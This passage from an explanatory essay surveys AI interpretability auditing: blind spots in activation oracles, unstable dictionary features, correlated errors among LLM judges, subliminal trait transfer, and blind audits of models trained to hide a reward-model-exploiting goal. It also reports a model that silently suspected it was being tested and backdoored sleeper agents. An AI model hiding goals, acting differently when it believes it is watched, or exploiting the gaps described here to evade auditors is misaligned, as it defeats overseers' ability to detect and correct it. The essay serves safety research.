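The effect was much smaller for the other subjects. When half of a cooperative subject's training was ordinary conversation, the base oracle recovered the word from clues 78% of the time, the other-word oracles 73% and the own oracle 66%. For strict subjects trained only on the game, the figures were 44%, 39% and 37%. The own oracle did as well as the others on "book" and better on "wave". No oracle recovered the word when somebody demanded it from these strict subjects. The evidence of a blind spot is therefore strong for one type of subject but weak for subjects that refuse, which more closely resemble a model that is hiding something.

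### The word inside the oracle

An oracle might miss a word because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't report it. Bersia and Gaintseva looked inside the oracles to find out which.

They first fitted a linear probe to each oracle's own activations near its last layer. From clue prompts, the probe identified which of the five words the subject was hiding about 93% of the time (chance is 20%), almost as often as in the base oracle. But the same ten subjects supplied both the training and test examples, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise each subject by some other feature.

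The next test used the oracle's own final step, which turns activations into a score for each of about 152,000 tokens. The test applied this step to the oracle's last-layer activations while the leaf subject was giving clues. "Leaf" typically ranked 3rd in the base oracle and between 15th and 367th in the other-word oracles. In the leaf oracle it ranked 8,788th, so that oracle was far from outputting the word even though a probe could find it fairly easily.

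The strongest evidence came from undoing part of the training. The researchers deleted the LoRA additions from six of the oracle's 36 layers at a time. Deleting them from the middle layers, 18 to 23, made the correct word 1.5 to 3 times as probable for all five words. For "wave", the probability rose from about 13% to 37%. This increase would be very unlikely if the oracle had never extracted the word. The recovery was partial and each word had only 20 prompts, but the result suggests that training had diverted the word before it reached the output.

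The failing oracles showed little sign that they were failing. On clues from the leaf subject, the leaf oracle gave its favourite answer an average probability of 86%, slightly more than the base oracle's 80%, although that answer was "leaf" much less often. An auditor who judged reliability by confidence would have trusted the leaf oracle over the base oracle.

### How a constant presence becomes background

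Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot for general habits. They used versions of OLMo-2, an open model with a billion weights, that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Each quirk had seven versions, which were trained differently but showed the quirk equally often. The team made one oracle from an Italian-food version, one from a submarine version and one from an ordinary version, then gave them activations from prompts unrelated to either subject. They had another language model guess the quirk from the oracles' answers.

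The Italian-food oracle consistently did worse than the others at revealing the food preference, even in versions that had acquired it by a different method, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as the ordinary oracle did. The submarine oracle was instead weak at revealing the submarine fixation. Tests with secret words in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, gave a similar result, so the effect is not limited to Qwen or to one team's software.

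Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which they describe as speculative. They treat an activation as a sum of parts, where *x* is the prompt:

```
ordinary model:           h(x) = m + d(x)
model with the quirk:     h(x) = m + q(x) + d(x)

m      the average activation
d(x)   the part that depends on the content of the prompt
q(x)   the part that represents Italian food
```

The food component *q*(*x*) may be stronger when the prompt is about cooking, but it is present to some extent throughout the oracle's training. The correct answers concern the content of the prompts and never depend on *q*(*x*). An oracle that responded to it by mentioning Italian food would be wrong every time. So the oracle learns to ignore the component, as it ignores the average activation.

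A toy calculation shows how this works. Suppose that the oracle's tendency to answer "Italian food" is *bq* + *c*, where *q* is the strength of the food component. At first *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, because the copied language model already associates that component with food. Training reduces the tendency to zero on its own examples, where "Italian food" is never the right answer:

| | Oracle trained on the ordinary model | Oracle trained on the quirky model |
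| --- | --- | --- |
| *q* in every training example | 0 | 3 |
| Tendency before training | 0 | 3, which is wrong every time |
| *b* and *c* after training | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and −0.3 |
| Tendency when auditing the quirky model (*q* = 3) | 3 | 0 |

The first oracle never had a reason to unlearn the connection. The second one did, and lost the ability that the auditor needs.

Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements mostly fit this explanation. They subtracted the original model's average activation on unrelated prompts from each subject's, then ranked every token by how strongly the difference pointed to it. For cooperative subjects trained only on the game, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked between 352nd and 734th, where chance would give about 75,000th, so the activations pointed to those words even when the subject was doing arithmetic. When half the training data was ordinary conversation, the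 words ranked between 20,800th and 38,900th, and for strict subjects they ranked lower on average. The blind spot was also much smaller in both cases. The exception is "book", which barely showed up on unrelated prompts but still produced a large blind spot.

If the explanation is right, the blind spot should be worst for habits that are always slightly active. A backdoor with a rare trigger adds nothing to ordinary activations, so a reader would not learn to ignore it, though it might still miss the backdoor for other reasons. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

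### Copied weights or copied activations

The experiments don't show that the oracle inherits the model's tendency to withhold its secret through the copied weights. Bersia and Gaintseva call each oracle a copy of its subject in their main text, but their training procedure describes every oracle as an addition to the original Qwen3-8B, with only the source of the activations differing. If that description is accurate, the oracles had none of the weights that made the subjects secretive, and learned their blind spots entirely from the activations. Fornasiere and colleagues changed the weights and the activations together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

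A second reader built from another company's model would share none of the audited model's weights. But if it learned from the same activations and answers as the first reader, it would presumably learn to ignore the same component.

Natural language autoencoders may have a similar gap. If every activation contains the same part *m*, the reconstructor can supply it from memory:

```
h    = m + d(x)
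R(z) = m + g(z)

loss = |h − R(z)|² = |d(x) − g(z)|²
```

Here *g*(*z*) is the part of the reconstruction that depends on the description. Since *m* has cancelled, mentioning it does not improve the verbaliser's score. The fraction of variance explained would not reveal the omission either, because variance measures only differences from the average. But the gap should be narrower than an oracle's. The quirk never appears in an oracle's training answers, whereas a verbaliser's score improves when it describes anything that varies, including a quirk that is stronger on some prompts than on others.

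One test on a much larger model was encouraging. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The variant learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made both halves of an autoencoder from the variant and trained them on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. The autoencoder's descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study. With the autoencoder, an automated auditor could identify the cause of the variant's behaviour without seeing its training data. A dictionary trained on generic text did not reliably help.

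Copying the weights may have helped here, because a reader made from the model before its alteration would never have encountered the Oxford study and so could hardly have named it. The result depended on the choice of layer. An autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The test doesn't show whether a reader made from the unaltered Haiku 3.5 would have done better or worse overall, but it does show that a reader made from a model with a hidden goal can find that goal.

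### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Choosing innocuous training data may not keep a reader clean. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it. They told one language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, the student, on them. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. In other experiments, a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through correct solutions to mathematics problems.

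The transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different original models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because they share an ancestor, according to Cloud and colleagues.

They also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher. When training minimises the squared difference between their outputs, the main idea is quite short:

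```
s        the weights that teacher and student both start from
s + δ    the teacher's weights after it learns the trait, with δ small
J        a table of how each output changes with each weight
Jᵀ       the same table with its rows and columns exchanged

teacher's outputs − student's outputs    ≈ Jδ
student's first training step            ≈ η JᵀJδ      (η is small and positive)
agreement between that step and δ        ≈ η |Jδ|²     (never negative)
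```

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the training input. The guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

The guarantee does not rule out transfer between different models, and later experiments have found some. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models, which exist in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student, and measured how much that probability had risen:

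| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In the OLMo family, identical models again had the largest median rise, 9.6 points compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the rest. Sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent. One likely reason, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the direction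 representing a trait in a model's activations is partly specific to that model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when training changed all the weights, and that it usually depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student model named the wolf in 50% of answers with the instructions from its training and in 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, so LoRA doesn't seem to be necessary. Whether the effect needs LoRA may not matter much for readers, because researchers commonly train activation oracles with LoRA. Nature Asia, reporting the study's publication in *Nature*, notes a broader limitation, which is that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

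Readers partly resemble the student in the theorem. A reader often starts from the audited model's weights and always trains on data that model produced. But the student imitates the teacher's outputs on the same input, whereas an activation oracle mostly learns answers that come from elsewhere, and a reconstructor receives a description instead of the original text. It is an open question whether an audited model passes traits to its reader in this way.

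Traits could also pass to the autoencoders through the warm start, which trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, earlier studies found that natural language carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do. If Opus 4.5 tended to leave something out of its summaries, every autoencoder that started from them could share the omission.

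### Finding a clean ancestor

In the experiments on blind spots, an oracle trained on a clean ancestor served the same purpose as the second compiler in diverse double-compiling. It could reveal the fault because it had no contact with it. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, a blind spot can arise without anyone planning it, because ordinary training can leave an oracle unable to detect the habit that an auditor most needs to find.

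A tester can choose a second compiler that is unrelated to the suspect one. An auditor has far fewer readers to choose from, because a reader has to make sense of the audited model's activations, and that is easiest for a reader made from a close relative of the model. The auditor may therefore have to settle for an early version of the model, the kind of substitute that Wheeler considers weaker.

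A version without the behaviour is easy to find if the behaviour came from an identifiable round of fine-tuning and the developer kept the weights from before it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that some behaviours emerge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and that others may develop gradually over several stages. In these cases, there may be no version that handles language well but lacks the behaviour. Their experiments were a worst case in one respect, because the oracles came from models that showed the quirk fully. An oracle made from a version with a faint quirk might still work.

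The auditor also has to know that the ancestor is clean. In the experiments this was easy, because the researchers had planted the quirks themselves. With a real model, the auditor would have to test the ancestor for a behaviour that nobody has identified yet, using tools that may share its faults.

Subtracting the ancestor's activations from the audited model's doesn't avoid the problem, because if the ancestor has the same quirk, the subtraction removes much of the evidence. Subtraction does often make a difference between two models easier to read, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to identify what a model had learned in fine-tuning.

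An auditor could hedge by making readers from checkpoints saved at several stages of training. If an early reader's reports repeatedly include a behaviour that is missing from a later reader's, the auditor has something to investigate. If none of the reports include it, the behaviour may be absent or may predate all the checkpoints. This is practical for activation oracles, which take ten GPU-hours each for a model the size of Qwen3-8B. Autoencoders need far more compute. For a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning alone took 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half).

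Anthropic may already get some of this protection without aiming for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that they usually make the readers for Anthropic's largest models from early snapshots. These readers seem to work on other versions of the models, though the team did not study this carefully. A reader made this way could not have learned to ignore a habit that appeared only later in training.

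It might also help to train one oracle on activations from many models with different quirks, and to include questions about those quirks. No quirk would then appear in every example, and some correct answers would mention a quirk. The oracle would still need to generalise to quirks that nobody had thought to plant.

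## Whether several independently made tools can be relied on

Diverse double-compiling ends by comparing two files, and nobody has to interpret the result. Auditors of neural networks can also use several tools, but they have no comparison as clear. The closest equivalent would be to train two dictionaries on the same activations and check that both contain the same directions. In the largest dictionaries researchers have compared this way, most of the directions differed.

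### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed used to set their starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, two dictionaries of about 131,000 directions each shared only 30% of their directions.

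The order of the directions in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them before comparing dictionaries. They measured how alike two directions are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to match each direction in one dictionary with a different direction in the other, so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the decoders and once with the encoders. They counted a direction as shared only if it had the same match both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, a dictionary and a shuffled copy of it would share every direction.

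Smaller dictionaries agreed more. Two with 32,768 directions, made for a much smaller model, shared 42% of them. Longer training also increased agreement. The kind of dictionary that penalises the total of the strengths was more consistent than the newer kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Adding more dictionaries matched more of the directions, but only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the directions in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were intelligible. One stood for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an auditor who used a different seed would not have had it.

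In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions that fail to recur are important. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 directions each on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 52% of the directions were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Their matching rule used only the decoders, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.) They then compared the effects of deleting stable and unstable directions, deleting four unstable ones for each stable one because unstable directions are active less often. Deleting the unstable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its real activations.

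So the stable directions carry most of the useful signal. The unstable ones weren't simply noise, though. As a group they occupied much the same region in every run, and each dictionary seems to have divided that region up in its own way. A toy example shows how two dictionaries can do this and still fail to match:

```
dictionary 1:   (1, 0, 0)           (0, 1, 0)           (0, 0, 1)
dictionary 2:   (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)    (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)    (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

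highest similarity between any two directions:   2/3, below 0.7
strengths for the activation (3, 3, 3):          3, 3, 3 in both
```

Both reconstruct this activation exactly and incur the same penalty, yet they share no directions. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Directions spread throughout the space reappeared in almost every run, while those confined to a single plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable direction in a real model arises this way.

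The deletion test measures average damage on ordinary text, so a direction that mattered only when a rare trigger appeared would seem worthless, and unstable directions are active less than half as often as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable directions of many runs, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. These dictionaries are attractive for general use, but an auditor who used one to look for a rare behaviour might lose the directions that would have revealed it.

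Differences between two dictionaries are therefore weak evidence of a problem, since sound dictionaries routinely differ. Agreement is more informative. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still gave many of the directions descriptions that scored well, but hardly any directions were stable. A direction that keeps reappearing therefore probably reflects something in the model. This helps an auditor who has found something suspicious, but is of little use if the auditor has found nothing, because both dictionaries were trained on the same text. If the trigger wasn't in that text, changing the seed won't add it.

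Dictionaries can also agree because they were not made independently. Another team had matched directions between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the published collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good match probably depended on this.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

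Combining tools of different kinds is more promising. But many of them rely on a language model to name a dictionary's directions, answer questions about activations or judge the transcripts of an audit. An auditor could give these jobs to models from different companies. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Models from different companies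 aren't always independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of correlated judges is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

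```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

nine judges, ρ = 0.391:    9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
unlimited judges:          1 / 0.391           ≈ 2.6
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of nine independent judges of the same quality would be right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

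Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with more recent models, which had to choose the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
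| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the third row come from three companies and are the most accurate, but their errors overlap the most. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, independence predicts that they will both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is 4.8%:

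```
both wrong = p² + ρ p(1 − p)
           = 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048
```

That is a little over seven times the independent rate, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured. So adding a second judge from another company reduces misses from 8% to about 5%, much as in the earlier example where half of each tool's misses had a shared cause.

The errors of leading and small models were barely correlated (0.07), which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number. Its verdicts were still less accurate than those of the three best judges, because the small models were so often wrong. On a second set of responses, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best. A weak judge can therefore be worth including, but perhaps not with a full vote.

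An auditor can investigate every alarm, even one raised by a single tool, instead of taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Investigating every alarm can make use of a single tool's correct result that a majority vote would discard, but it also means more false alarms, each of which somebody has to check by other means.

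None of these experiments tested models on naming directions or on spotting a hidden goal. Some answers counted as errors may also be cases where the official answer is doubtful, particularly in Kohli's data, where the official answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlations for auditing work could be higher or lower, but assuming they are near zero would be optimistic.

### Answers that don't come from the activations

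An activation oracle can also agree with a model that merely reads the transcript because it is itself a capable language model and can answer from general knowledge without using the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a study by researchers in a training programme under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, found a clear case. The researchers asked oracles about Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The oracles named facts that the models had withheld, but they did just as well or better without the activations. The oracles were copies of Qwen, so they had already learned these facts.

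Another test kept the text the same but changed the information the model was given. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B logic and arithmetic puzzles, some with a necessary fact missing, then took the activations from stretches of text that were identical in both versions. An oracle that could detect the model's confusion should have answered differently for the two versions, but the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. In a further test, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum just before the model gave it, and it kept replying 10 or 12 whatever the sum was.

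A probe did better than the oracle at one of these jobs. The researchers collected answers in which a hint about the user's opinion had changed the model's choice, although its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They scored each tool by how often it ranked such an answer above an uninfluenced one, so guessing gives 50%. The oracle scored about 60% at best, and the probe scored 77%. They tested the probe on its own training examples, so 77% is probably too high. Still, the comparison suggests that an oracle can miss information present in the activations, as in the experiments on blind spots.

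The oracles could detect when the researchers had nudged a model's activations very slightly towards talking like a pirate, before any change was visible in the text. But an auditor who gets the same answer from an oracle and from a model that has read the transcript may have only one source. The auditor can easily check this by putting the same question to the oracle without the activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends making this a standard check.

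### Reading neurons directly

A tool that needs no separate training would be a more independent second check. The obvious candidates are the model's own neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Each neuron has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers in the weights. The model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the activations it passes on. Using neurons doesn't require choosing another random seed or a separate training text, which could omit relevant examples. An auditor can read a neuron's output vector from the weights even if the neuron responds only to a trigger the auditor has never seen.

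Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, the typical neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Opinion has shifted quickly in the past year. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionaries for describing a model's computation. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata adds that the number depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

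*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. A neuron may be easy to understand, but someone still has to describe it, and if a language model does so, the description is again exposed to the mistakes that language models share.

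A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on safety problems. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. By the common-cause calculation, a weaker tool can still be the better addition if its weaknesses differ from those of the other tools. However, the method for fine-tuned models compares each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, so it needs the original to be clean, as some of the readers do.

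An auditor also can't read descriptions of all the neurons a model needs for every token, so another program has to decide which ones to show. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token and the largest about 286,000. The average prediction error could also hide the loss of a rare behaviour, as it could with dictionaries. A method that ignores weak activations might miss a backdoor that depends on weak activations in many neurons.

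### Predictions and interventions

When there are no two files to compare, auditors can test what a tool implies. Tigges and colleagues did this with descriptions that AI agents had written after experimenting on neurons. A model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, a fairly easy contrast. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and put in values that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

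As with bit-for-bit comparison, nobody has to judge whether a prediction in these tests came true, because the neuron's activation is a number. It also doesn't matter much if the same language model wrote the description and made the prediction, because a mistake shared by both will produce a wrong number. But this works only for claims about things a computer can measure. No single number corresponds to the claim that a model wants to please its graders, so the auditor first has to turn that claim into predictions about behaviour.

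Interventions test whether what a tool has found affects the model's behaviour. If a direction represents a backdoor's trigger, adding or removing it should switch the behaviour on or off. The experiment needs a comparison with random directions, because pushing a model hard enough in any direction changes what it does. For example, *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 paper by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports attempts to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to catch "sleeper agents", which are models with a planted backdoor. Pushing activations along it worked no better than pushing them along random directions. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

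The probe may still have been right about which models were about to misbehave, because a direction can track misbehavior without causing it. A successful intervention that beats random directions is good evidence for what a tool has found, but a failed one doesn't show whether the finding was false or the intervention was badly aimed. Researchers can also intervene only on directions that a tool has already identified.

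Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several such checks on their natural language autoencoders. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was in a test and didn't say so. The team checked for this with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts seems to be the more independent check, because other interpretability methods mostly start from the same model's activations. An auditor can instead remove the details that make a scenario look staged and watch whether the model acts differently. Since these checks started from something in the autoencoder's descriptions, they don't estimate how much the descriptions missed.

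### Blind audits

To estimate what tools miss, researchers need models with faults that they know about and the auditors don't. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. One group at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The later test on Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same sort of planted goal. Four other teams, who had not been told about the goal, then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

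This was an important result because the auditors couldn't unconsciously steer towards an answer they already had. It is less clear how much the tools that read activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included the documents that had taught the model about the biases. Most outside auditors of a commercial model would not have that access, and a behaviour that emerged by itself might have no such documents. More encouragingly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some automated audits with natural language autoencoders succeeded without the training data.

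Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a contest that includes only flawed models can't measure false positives. A better experiment would mix many model organisms with ordinary models and run every tool on all of them. Researchers could then measure how often the tools fail together, as Knight and Leveson did for programs, and so how much each extra tool helps.

Even a good score might not carry over to faults that nobody planted. Researchers usually create a model organism by a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which may shift the model's activations by a fairly constant amount, whatever the prompt. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* suggests, citing earlier work, that this is why oracles did well on model organisms in their original tests but poorly on more realistic tasks. Oracles are good at detecting a small constant shift, as they did with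 the pirate. A habit that a model acquired gradually, along with everything else it learned, might not cause such a shift.

The planted behaviours are also limited to ones that somebody thought of and knew how to produce. In most experiments the researchers still have the original model and can compare it with the altered one. The contestants know there is something to find and keep looking until they find it, but an auditor who has found nothing in a real model has to decide when to stop. The models have also seldom been rewarded in training for evading the tools. A determined attacker could hide a behaviour better than these experiments do, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple networks can contain a backdoor that no efficient test would find.

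### An MRI or a portfolio

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the goal of these methods to an MRI scan for AI, which would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If an auditor found nothing suspicious with such a scan, that would be meaningful evidence that the model lacked these problems.

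Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that any such scan is coming. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that current tools make too many errors, and that it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a model. Studying a model's behaviour isn't reliable either, since a capable model could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences.

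The evidence since then mostly favours Nanda. The neuron results support Amodei, because they suggest that the inside of a network may be much less tangled than researchers feared in 2025. If so, one large source of error in dictionaries might be avoidable. But even if the parts are readable, a scan isn't reliable unless somebody can also show that the parts an auditor skipped were harmless. Anthropic's own interpretability team seems to have moved away from trying to fully understand how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this used to be the team's main focus, and that over the past year it has given priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. That makes it more urgent to have a tool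 that reads activations, even an imperfect one.

The number of methods in a portfolio is a poor measure of its reliability. Two dictionaries, an oracle and a panel of judges may be worth little more than one method if both dictionaries were trained on the same text, and one company's model named their directions, provided the weights for the oracle and was one of the judges. A probe, a reading of the neurons, an investigation of behaviour by people and a search of the training data would probably do better, because they have fewer reasons to fail together. They still can, for instance if the trigger never comes up in any of them.
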